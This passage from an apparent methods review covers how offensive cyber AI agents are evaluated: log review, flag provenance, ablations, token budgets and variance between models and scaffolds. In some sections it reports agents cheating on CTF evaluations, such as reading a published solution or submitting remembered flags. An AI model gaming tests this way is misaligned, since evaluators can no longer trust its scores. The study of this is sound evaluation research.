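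The scores in that example were unexpectedly low, and after looking at the transcripts, the researchers suspected that refusals were partly responsible. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from earnest effort to persistent refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time on 400 samples. The researchers then broadened one category to include agents that gave up on a task as unsolvable, and checked the new version against the same samples, which is a small case of tuning on the test set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the final version on samples that were not used to refine it.

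Different methods of reading logs can produce very different results. CAISI reported in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) that at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. The comparable figure for Kouremetis and colleagues' first prompt is about 15%, but Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them web search tools and used a broader definition of cheating. They also suspect that anti-cheating instructions suppressed some cheating in other evaluations. Readers need the prompt, the list of tools and the definition to compare the two rates, and CAISI encourages evaluators to share information about their review methods alongside their results.

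### Where the flag came from

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, used logs to check whether agents had carried out the attacks their scores implied. They ran six models in D-CIPHER on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Their software, CTF-Abacus, orders each run's actions and labels every step by phase and technique. It then finds the first step that exploits the target, the first place the flag appears and the first submission. A flag counts as a genuine solve if it came from the target after an exploit.

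Two language models from different developers judged the runs separately. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning to decide whether the model had worked them out, remembered them or guessed them.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a visible attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The model's reasoning, confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
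| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. The share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small CTF benchmark, to 31.0% on Cybench. Counting only flags with a visible attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed some rankings. This strict count penalises legitimate work, since a model that solves a cipher in its reasoning may leave no visible attack.

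An unsupported flag also doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill. In one Cybench run, a network fault kept Claude Opus 4.8 from reaching the target and attempting the intended attack, so it found the organisers' public solution and read the flag there. Kirgis and colleagues argue against treating any route to the answer as a sign of ability, because a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. Real attackers can look up published flaws in common software, but they are unlikely to find a written solution for one company's network.

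The labels are fairly reliable but not certain. In a sample of 92, security researchers agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solves and 86.7% of the labels for flags without a demonstrated attack. The software has no official solutions to compare with, and on very easy challenges even a person may not be able to tell an exploit from a shortcut. The paper also excludes 47 runs as impossible to evaluate but doesn't explain what was wrong with them. Simpler checks did much worse. A keyword search of the command that produced the flag picked out about 28% of the supported flags and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for separating them.

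This kind of analysis has a more basic limit when used to divide credit between a model and its engineers, because it traces the source of the flag but not the source of the idea for the attack. If the prompt explains a method and the agent carries it out, the flag still counts as a genuine solve. A reviewer would need to compare the steps in the log with the prompt version and mark the ones a person had suggested.

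### What logs leave out

A log contains only what the software recorded. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, more than three-quarters of one model's messages had no commentary, so readers could see its commands but often no stated reason for them. Logs may also omit a provider's hidden instructions. Tests in an ordinary chat window do not appear in the study's logs, and a team can delete runs it does not want to report. Numbering the runs in sequence would at least show where some are missing.

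Run logs also omit ideas that researchers rejected without testing. An engineer may think of five ways to phrase an instruction, dismiss four from experience and test one. The log would show a single version, although the engineer chose it from five. Kouremetis and colleagues, for instance, drafted several anti-cheating instructions by hand and published only the two they chose as best representing a plain rule and a threat. If they never ran the others, even a complete set of logs would not contain them. Dated drafts would recover some of these choices, but not the ones an engineer made before writing anything down.

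## Component ablations at equal budgets

In a component ablation, a team removes or replaces one part of the scaffold, such as a tool or an instruction, and runs the agent again to measure how much the score changes. The team has to rerun the agent because a log shows how it found a flag, but not whether it would have found the flag without that part. Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the budget.

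The best-known argument for ablations in machine learning comes from Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They complain that researchers often make many changes to a method and report only the total improvement, even when a single change produced nearly all of it. Readers then assume that every change was necessary, and the researchers appear to have contributed several improvements when they never found out which changes worked. Sometimes none of them did. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study that traced a series of published gains, credited to new neural network designs, to better hyperparameter tuning. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) make a similar complaint about hacking agents, whose builders often bundle design, prompts and tools together, which makes it hard to tell what they gained over a simple agent.

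### Removing, adding and combining parts

Suppose a team starts with an agent that can only run commands. The team builds a second version with a planner, which makes the model write a plan before it acts, a third with an extra tool, such as a debugger, and a fourth with both. It then tests all four versions on the same tasks.

| | Without the extra tool | With the extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 30% | 45% |
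| With the planner | 40% | 60% |

The planner and the tool together raise the score by 30 points. If the team removes one part at a time from the full agent, it credits the planner with 15 points (60 − 45) and the tool with 20 (60 − 40), for a total of 35, which is more than the whole gain. If it adds one part at a time to the bare agent, it credits the planner with 10 points and the tool with 15, for a total of only 25.

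Both calculations are correct. They differ because the parts help more in combination than separately, and the size of this effect is the interaction:

`interaction = both − planner only − tool only + bare = 60 − 40 − 45 + 30 = 5`

Removal counts those five points twice, once for each part, while addition leaves them out.

A factorial comparison tests every combination of components, so the team can average each component's gain over the two possible orders of adding them. The planner adds 10 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, for an average of 12.5. The tool's average is 17.5, and the two averages sum to the full gain of 30 points. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is only a convention for dividing a joint gain. No version of this agent gains 12.5 points from a planner, so the team should also publish all four scores.

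The interaction can also be negative, when two parts do much the same job. Removing either one then understates its contribution, because the other still does that job. *NetAgent* (2026) reports an extreme example from a defensive agent that looks for attacks in network traffic. The agent is scored by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Removing its database of attack knowledge lowered F1 by 5.39 points when the agent also had trained classifiers, but by 68.94 points in a setting without them. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the database contributed little.

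Full factorial comparisons get expensive because k parts make 2^k versions. For a scaffold with seven parts, removing one part at a time takes 8 versions, including the full scaffold, while a factorial comparison takes 128. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, three attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $1,200 per version, so the removal study would cost $9,600 and the factorial one $153,600. Most teams would do better to remove each part in turn and test combinations of only the two or three parts they expect to interact.

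Removing components is useful to someone who wants to simplify a finished agent. Adding components is more useful for separating the model's capability from the researchers' input, because it starts from what the model can do with little help. A removal study may never report the model's score at that starting point.

If every team added parts to the same simple agent, their results would also be easier to compare. Happe and Cito built Cochise partly for this purpose. It has 630 lines of code, while three other hacking agents have between 1,822 and 9,100 lines of core code by their count. But Cochise already has a planner and a store of shared knowledge, so a team that wanted to measure the value of either would first have to remove it.

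### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 95%

The published scores on InterCode-CTF are a good historical case, because the last team to raise them also ran ablations. In 2023, Yang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent solved 40 of the 100 tasks. The next year, Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and the EnIGMA paper reported 72 of 100. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

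Part of this rise comes from the smaller number of tasks. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues left out, it solved 85% of the remaining ones and trails the new agent by 10 points instead of 23.

Turtayev and colleagues also reran the benchmark's original agent design on their 85 tasks, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
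| Original design, GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Original design, GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Original design, GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original design, GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Final design, GPT-4o alone | 5 | 79 |
| Final design, GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

The 79 solved tasks make up the 92% success rate that Petrov and Volkov attribute to five weeks of elicitation. The usual summary, "from 40% to 92%", compares one attempt by GPT-4 with five attempts by GPT-4o on a shorter list of tasks. The rerun still supports their main claim. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 in the original design, so the newer model can't explain the rise. The number of attempts can't explain it either, because GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts in the original design and 79 with five in the new one. Longer attempts may explain some of it, because the final agent had 30 turns per attempt and the original had 10.

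To find out which parts mattered, the team then changed one thing at a time in the final agent.

| Change to the final agent | Solved (of 85) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o mini thinks and acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| Original command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No added software packages | 78 | 3 |
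| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Using a weaker model caused the largest loss, so the scaffold does not account for all of the agent's performance. Removing structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes a model answer in a fixed format, caused the next largest. Structured output helped the agent submit flags correctly, write valid commands and run Python code reliably. METR would probably call most of the failures it prevented spurious, since they have little to do with hacking. This suggests that structured output, the most valuable of the team's ablated changes, let the model use skills it already had. The longer time limit probably did the same.

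The software packages are closer to human expertise. The team installed programs that the model had tried to use, as well as a tool that people often use for cryptography challenges. Without the added packages, the model solved only three fewer tasks, perhaps because it could write its own code instead.

Turtayev and colleagues consider their most significant change to be ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each action, but the table has no row for this change. Their evidence for it comes from comparing whole designs during development, and those designs also differed in other ways. The table also has no row for a single attempt, or for removing the custom system instructions, where readers might expect to find human knowledge of hacking.

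The effects in the five rows that change only the scaffold add up to 21 tasks. With GPT-4o alone, the final design solved 36 more tasks than the original did with ten attempts. ReAct and other changes without a row presumably account for some of the 15-task difference, and components that compensate for each other's removal may account for more.

Allowing five attempts also makes each part look less important. If removing a part cuts the agent's chance of solving a task from 100% to 50% per attempt, the agent will still solve it within five attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5), so the part will seem to contribute almost nothing.

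Turtayev and colleagues tuned their agent on the same tasks they reported, which may have made some components look more useful than they are. They also suspected that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training. When they told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of these took one or two turns, which the team read as a sign that the tasks were easy. In another run, the agent went to a web address that belonged to a different task. If the agent remembered some flags, it could submit them no matter which component was removed, which would also make the ablations underestimate the scaffold's effect.

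### Ablations of other offensive agents

*APT-Agent* tests every combination of two parts. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a penetration-testing agent, meaning one that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. One part, the rectifier, repairs calls to hacking modules that the model has made up. The other, called the CMM, cuts out redundant actions. The agent completed the whole attack this many times out of 70:

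| | Without the CMM | With the CMM |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rectifier | 38 | 50 |
| With the rectifier | 46 | 59 |

Removal and addition give similar results here. Removing the rectifier loses 9 successes and removing the CMM loses 13, while adding each alone gains 8 and 12, respectively. The interaction is 1. Averaging the two estimates for each component gives 8.5 for the rectifier and 12.5 for the CMM, which add up to the total gain of 21. Based on the logs, the rectifier appears to have helped by recovering calls to nonexistent modules. In the ablation runs, the model called 53 modules, of which 16 did not exist, and the rectifier recovered 10 of those calls.

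For PentestGPT v2, the order of the changes is more of a problem. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that a layer of tools raised the agent's score on XBOW, a set of CTF-style challenges, from 54 to 68, and that a memory system raised it from 77 to 85. The first gain is measured from a basic agent with a command line, and the second from a version that was already much better. The numbers therefore look like steps in a sequence, although the paper describes the study as disabling individual components. If memory had been added first, its gain might have been larger or smaller than 8 points.

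The same tools added nothing on GOAD, a practice network of five Windows servers, where the agent took over two machines with or without them. According to the paper, agents mostly fail CTF challenges for engineering reasons that better tools can fix, whereas GOAD requires planning. Adding memory took the agent from three machines to four because it could keep track of stolen passwords over a long attack, though one extra machine is weak evidence. How much a component helps on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help on another.

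In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the agent's five-field response, leaving only the action. With the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved six tasks instead of seven, and GPT-4o solved five instead of seven. But GPT-4o's average on the guiding questions rose from 40.1% to 44.4%.

A team can also replace the model inside one part. In *NetAgent*, using a much smaller model to write and run code lowered the score by only 0.06 points, because the scaffold caught and repaired its mistakes. Replacing the model that made the final decisions lowered it by 17.54 points. The model's quality mattered less where engineers had built good error recovery, so a score from that part alone would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

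### Holding tokens and attempts equal

Adding a component to an agent often increases its token use. A planner writes plans, and a critic model reads another model's output. If the full agent also gets a larger token budget than the reduced one, the ablation measures the combined effect of the component and the extra budget.

AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, which means that each doubling added about the same number of points. If b is the gain per doubling, then

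`gain from budget alone ≈ b × log2(tokens with the part / tokens without it)`

AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so b is about 5.4 points per doubling. A critic that doubled this agent's token use would have to add more than 5.4 points to be better than letting the agent run longer.

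It is hard to avoid this problem by choosing a budget so large that more tokens no longer help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined ten models on AISI's 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, which they define as a score rising at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

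A tight budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). One model's time horizon (the length of task it could complete 80% of the time) rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million.

Under a tight budget, a component that saves tokens can look as if it gives an agent new abilities. On one of *APT-Agent*'s targets, the CMM cut the average number of steps in the data-theft stage from 52 to 3. With a limit of 30 steps for that stage, the agent would usually fail without the CMM. With a limit of 200, it might succeed either way, and the CMM would only make it faster.

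For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. Their curve plots, for every number of tokens t, the share of attempts that had succeeded by then:

`S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts`

A team that records the token count at each success can draw this curve for the full agent and for every reduced version. If the full agent's curve is higher throughout, the removed component helps at any budget in the range. If the curves meet at the largest budget, the component mainly saves tokens.

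The team can get results for all the lower budgets from one set of runs. When Kassianik and colleagues replayed their Cybench runs with the $0.80 cut-off, some models' scores fell far more than others'. They estimated a margin of error by resampling the tasks.

| Model | Score with $0.80 limit | Full score | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
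| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |

If an ablation accidentally gave the full agent the larger budget, the new part would appear to add almost 19 points on Claude Opus 4.8 and fewer than 3 on GPT-5.5, even if it did nothing. Replay can't show what an agent would do above its original limit. It is also less accurate if the agent knows its budget, because an agent that knew it had only $0.80 might work differently. Kassianik and colleagues' agents did not know their budgets.

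The number of attempts matters as much as their length. On InterCode-CTF, going from one attempt to ten added 13 tasks for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-4o, a larger gain than in any row of the ablation table. Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method that tests five possible actions at each step and continues from the best two. It beat the original agent, but giving the ReAct agent several attempts worked better. If they had compared Tree of Thoughts only with single attempts, they might have credited its design with gains that any extra search would bring.

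Even with the same total number of tokens, results can depend on how the team divides them among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, the ten short attempts scored 72.0% and the long one 65.7% at 10 million tokens in total, but the short attempts scored higher only somewhere above 5 million. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with it. They did not run this comparison on hacking tasks. The number of answers an agent may submit within an attempt should also be equal. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points on the five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect.

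Tokens are a fair unit only when every version uses the same model. Plans written by o1-preview probably cost more per token than those written by GPT-4o, so an ablation of that planner should hold dollar spending equal or report both tokens and dollars. Cochise labels every model call in its logs with the component that made it, so readers can see how much of the budget went to planning and how much to recovering from errors.

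Even at equal budgets, a scaffold's effect can be hard to isolate. AISI's scaffold compacted its agents' history, which let them continue past their normal context limit, and AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Running the same models without compaction would at least show what compaction added.

### How small ablations fail

Suppose a team adds a tool to its agent and runs the agent once on each of 40 tasks with the tool and once without it. With the tool, the agent solves six tasks it had failed and fails one it had solved. The score rises by five tasks, or 12.5 percentage points, which many papers would present as a clear success.

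A paired test compares the two versions task by task. The 33 tasks with the same result in both runs can't show which version is better, so only the seven that changed count. If the tool made no difference, each of those seven would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let n be the number of tasks that changed and m the smaller of the two counts, here 1. The exact p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance, is

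`p = 2 × [C(n,0) + … + C(n,m)] / 2^n = 2 × (1 + 7) / 128 = 0.125`

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. Chance alone would produce such a result one time in eight (p = 0.125), well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of six to none would give p = 0.031. With 80 tasks and the same proportions (12 newly solved and 2 newly lost), p falls to 0.013.

Ignoring the pairing would make the test even weaker. If the score rose from 18 tasks to 23, a standard test that treated the two runs as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.26. Teams should therefore publish results for each task, since readers can't calculate the paired test from two percentages.

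Most of the InterCode-CTF ablations have effects too small to be statistically significant. A loss of four tasks gives a p-value of at least 0.125, and a loss of two gives at least 0.5, even if no task changed in the other direction. Only using the weaker model and removing structured output could have significant effects, with p-values as low as 0.002 and 0.008 respectively, so the order of the other five rows means very little. Cybench's losses of one and two tasks are also too small to be significant.

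Interactions are even harder to measure than the effects of single parts. If all the results in *APT-Agent* are independent, the averaged credits of 8.5 and 12.5 successes each have a standard error of about 3.8, and the interaction has a standard error of about 7.5. The estimated interaction of 1 success is therefore compatible with parts that strongly help each other or that largely duplicate each other.

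Results vary even more in long attacks on live networks. In Happe and Cito's five runs with Claude Opus 4.7, Cochise took over an average of 37.75 accounts per hour, with a standard deviation of 20.13. By a standard power calculation, a team would need more than 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a component that raised this rate by a fifth. Runs cost about $21 an hour, so few teams will pay for that many.

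Teams can get more information from a small benchmark by running each task several times and comparing success rates task by task. They should rerun the full agent together with the reduced versions, because its original score is often the best of many and so partly luck, which makes removing any part look harmful. Testing several ablations also raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 30% even if no part matters.

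### Broken parts, retuning and labour

Removing one part of an agent can disable another. In Turtayev and colleagues' final agent, the planning step came just before turn 12. Unless they moved it, the ten-turn version never reached it. That version's score would then reflect the loss of both the extra turns and the plan, which would fit its result of 77, one below the version without a plan. Similarly, if a team removes a debugger but leaves its instructions in the prompt, the agent may waste turns trying to call it. The team should read some transcripts from each reduced version to check that it fails for the intended reason. Another option is to replace a part with something simpler, as the *NetAgent* team did when they swapped a structured memory for plain notes, which lowered the score by 35.57 points.

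The remaining parts also keep settings that the team chose for the full agent. Without a planner, an agent might need a different prompt or more turns, and a few days of tuning might recover much of the loss. Removing a part without retuning therefore tends to overstate how much it contributes. Adding a part to a bare agent tends to understate this, because the team has not yet adapted the agent's prompt to the new part. A team could retune each version for the same number of iterations, but this multiplies the work, and most teams would probably have to limit it to the one or two parts that matter most to their claims.

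Ablations also don't measure how much work a component took to build. Structured output accounted for eight solved tasks on InterCode-CTF, and OpenAI had already done most of the work of building it. Other components take months to build. *Incalmo* (2025) describes an agent for attacking whole networks. The model chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and hand-written programs carry them out. The team first studied logs from earlier systems by hand. In the best of these systems, 47–90% of commands were irrelevant to the attack, and 6–41% of the relevant tasks were carried out incorrectly. The team then wrote about 8,000 lines of code, including the programs that select and run known exploits. When it replaced those programs with language-model agents, the agents performed poorly.

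That replacement is good evidence that the hand-written programs matter. It also suggests that much of the system's hacking skill came from people, since the programs handled steps that the models often got wrong. But the ablation results would be the same whether the programs took a week or a year to write. Line counts don't help much either. Happe and Cito count 4,902 lines in Incalmo's core and 52,603 in its whole repository, while its developers report 8,000. To show how much work each part took, a team would have to record engineer-hours by part and report them with the ablation results.

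Lipton and Steinhardt describe ablations as neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and they recommend studying errors as well. For offensive agents, this means reading the logs of tasks whose outcomes changed. If adding a planner lets an agent solve five more tasks, the logs could show whether the plans contained the idea for each attack or merely kept the agent from running out of turns.

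## Dividing credit between model and scaffold

Component ablations measure what one part of a scaffold adds to one agent. To compare the whole scaffold's contribution with the model's, researchers have to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. They can then divide the variation between scores into shares for the model and the scaffold, but they can't divide a single score this way. An agent that solves 60% of a benchmark would solve nothing if it lacked either its model or a scaffold to run its commands, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the 60%.

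### The variance decomposition

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues split the variance of a grid of scores as follows:

`total variance = model variance + scaffold variance + interaction`

Model variance is the variance of the models' average scores, and scaffold variance is the variance of the scaffolds' average scores. The interaction is the variance that these averages leave unexplained, which arises because a scaffold can help some models more than others. Suppose that two models get these scores, in per cent, in two scaffolds:

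| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 45 | 57.5 | 51.25 |

The model averages each lie 1.25 points from the overall average, so the model variance is 1.25², or about 1.6. The scaffold averages each lie 6.25 points away, so the scaffold variance is 39.1. If the effects of model and scaffold added up, model A would score 43.75 in scaffold 1 (50 + 45 − 51.25). It scores 40, which is 3.75 points lower. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 3.75 points, so the interaction variance is 3.75², or 14.1. Before rounding, the three variances add up to 54.7. The scaffold accounts for 71% of this total, the interaction for 26% and the model for 3%.

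The choice of model can matter despite the small model variance. Model B leads by 10 points in scaffold 1 and model A leads by 5 in scaffold 2, so the two leads partly cancel in the averages.

Zhang and colleagues also use the names "model variance" and "scaffold variance" for the two quantities in their headline ratio. They calculate how much each model's score varies across scaffolds and average the results to get scaffold variance, then do the same for each scaffold across models to get model variance. In the example, this gives 53.1 for scaffolds and 15.6 for models, a ratio of 3.4, while the ratio of the corresponding parts in the equation is 25. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of medical agents, proves that both averages include the whole interaction. The same factor, scaffold or model, therefore always has the larger variance in both ratios, but the ratios can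 differ widely in size.

### The argument for disclosing scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues argue that every agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. They add that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often accounts for as much of the variance in scores as the model does, or more. They conclude that comparisons between models are invalid if researchers don't disclose their scaffolds.

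Scores clearly depend on both the model and the scaffold. But Zhang and colleagues also treat error recovery and coherence over long runs as properties of the scaffold rather than the model, which seems too strong. Even in Cybench's short-memory agent, a model could keep an old clue by repeating it in later responses, and some models are probably better at this than others.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim about variance on leaderboard data and an experiment. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, the scores of six leading models span 4.9 points in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. But different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the public data can't show which features caused the differences.

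The experiment tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Each agent had a 50-step limit and attempted every task twice. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the model's context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold summarised older steps, retried failed calls and described errors more clearly. The full scaffold also made the model check its work, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

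| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In the averages used to calculate their ratio, scaffolds varied 7.8 times as much as models. The equation gives about 0.6 for model variance, 16.7 for scaffold variance and 1.8 for their interaction. Most of the benefit of the better scaffolds was therefore common to all three models.

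Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts, so they are weak evidence that the ranking really changed.

### Dependence on the chosen models and scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues chose three models that scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a coding leaderboard. They designed the scaffolds to differ in features they expected to matter, and the weakest had no way of recovering from errors. A grid built like this will almost always show more variance between scaffolds than between models. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their ratio is universal.

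Adding one model to the earlier example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose model C scores 10 in scaffold 1 and 15 in scaffold 2. The scaffolds haven't changed, but their share of the variance drops from 71% to 7%, and the models' share rises from 3% to 90%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. On questions that required searching long patient histories, scores varied less between scaffolds than between models, with a ratio of 0.64. When they calculated the ratio for only three of the five models, it rose to 1.45.

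The strongest evidence for the importance of models comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran both in a shared scaffold, Terminus-2, and in a scaffold from its own developer. After adjustment for differences between benchmarks, the range of estimated model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. But the models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much smaller GPT-5 nano, so a wide range of model effects was to be expected.

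Zhang and colleagues would say that this result falls outside their thesis, which covers only models of comparable strength. But they judge comparability by leaderboard scores, which depend on scaffolds, and they list this as an unsolved problem. Without an independent measure of comparability, a defender of the thesis could dismiss contrary results by saying the models were too different.

There is no natural population of scaffolds to sample from either. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered study, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. More capable models were predicted to depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds.

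The effect of a scaffold can also change with the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured models' safety rather than their ability, found that the average effect of scaffolds was small. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large, and the scaffold changed one model's result on one benchmark by 47.5 points. Large effects in opposite directions can therefore average out to nearly zero.

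Shares of variance depend on what researchers count in the total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes differences between tasks and benchmarks, and it attributes about 33% of the variance to task difficulty and 0.9% to the interaction between model and scaffold. Averaging each agent's score over all the tasks first removes those differences from the total, so a study that does this can report a much larger interaction share without contradicting these figures.

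### Scaffold swaps and plain reruns

Zhang and colleagues' equation has no term for run-to-run noise, although one of the statistics they recommend reporting does include an error term. When each model runs only once in each scaffold, noise can't be distinguished from interaction. If each score in the two-by-two example has a standard error of 5 points, which is plausible for a benchmark of about 40 tasks, chance alone adds an average of 6.25 (5² / 4) to each part of the variance. The model variance of 1.6 is smaller than that, and the interaction of 14.1 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). Only the scaffold variance is clearly larger than chance would be expected to produce (p ≈ 0.01).

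Wang and colleagues ran every combination of model and scaffold three times. Averaged over four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and reruns for the remaining 18%. On one kind of task that agents rarely solved, reruns accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

The most direct challenge to claims about scaffolds comes from Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, who compared scaffold swaps with plain reruns. They ran seven models in three finished scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified. They also reran every model in at least one scaffold without changing anything. For each pair of runs, they counted the tasks that the agent solved in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median results were:

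| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks. Running the same agent again changed about as many outcomes, so some of those 12 differences would probably have appeared without a change of scaffold. The scaffolds may have led the model to different solutions, but these differences are not strong evidence that they did.

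Liu and Han also compared the scaffolds' average scores, using up to 445 easier tasks and four models. They could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant, so a team that had made only the second run could have published a scaffold effect that the combined results did not support.

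Some pairings did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it didn't let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. Model and scaffold interacted here, since the same scaffold was worse with one model and better with another.

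The study can't rule out smaller effects. With 45 tasks, its tests would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved at least 93% of the easier tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have improved those results only slightly.

Liu and Han cite a similar result from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Scores span 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of these scores come from single runs, so part of each range is noise. Comparing the ranges also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because twelve scores usually cover a wider range than five. If both sets were random samples from normal distributions, scores would vary about 2.5 times as much across models as across scaffolds, rather than 3.4 times, which is the ratio of the raw ranges.

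In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the two runs of each of the nine combinations differ by at most one task out of 100. But Liu and Han cite other research in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores on a 100-task subset should vary more than scores on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues call theirs "final runs" and don't report any earlier ones, so readers can't tell whether the close agreement is due to luck or selection. Even with much more noise, chance would be unlikely to produce the gains of 8.5 to 13 points that all three models made between the minimal and full scaffolds.

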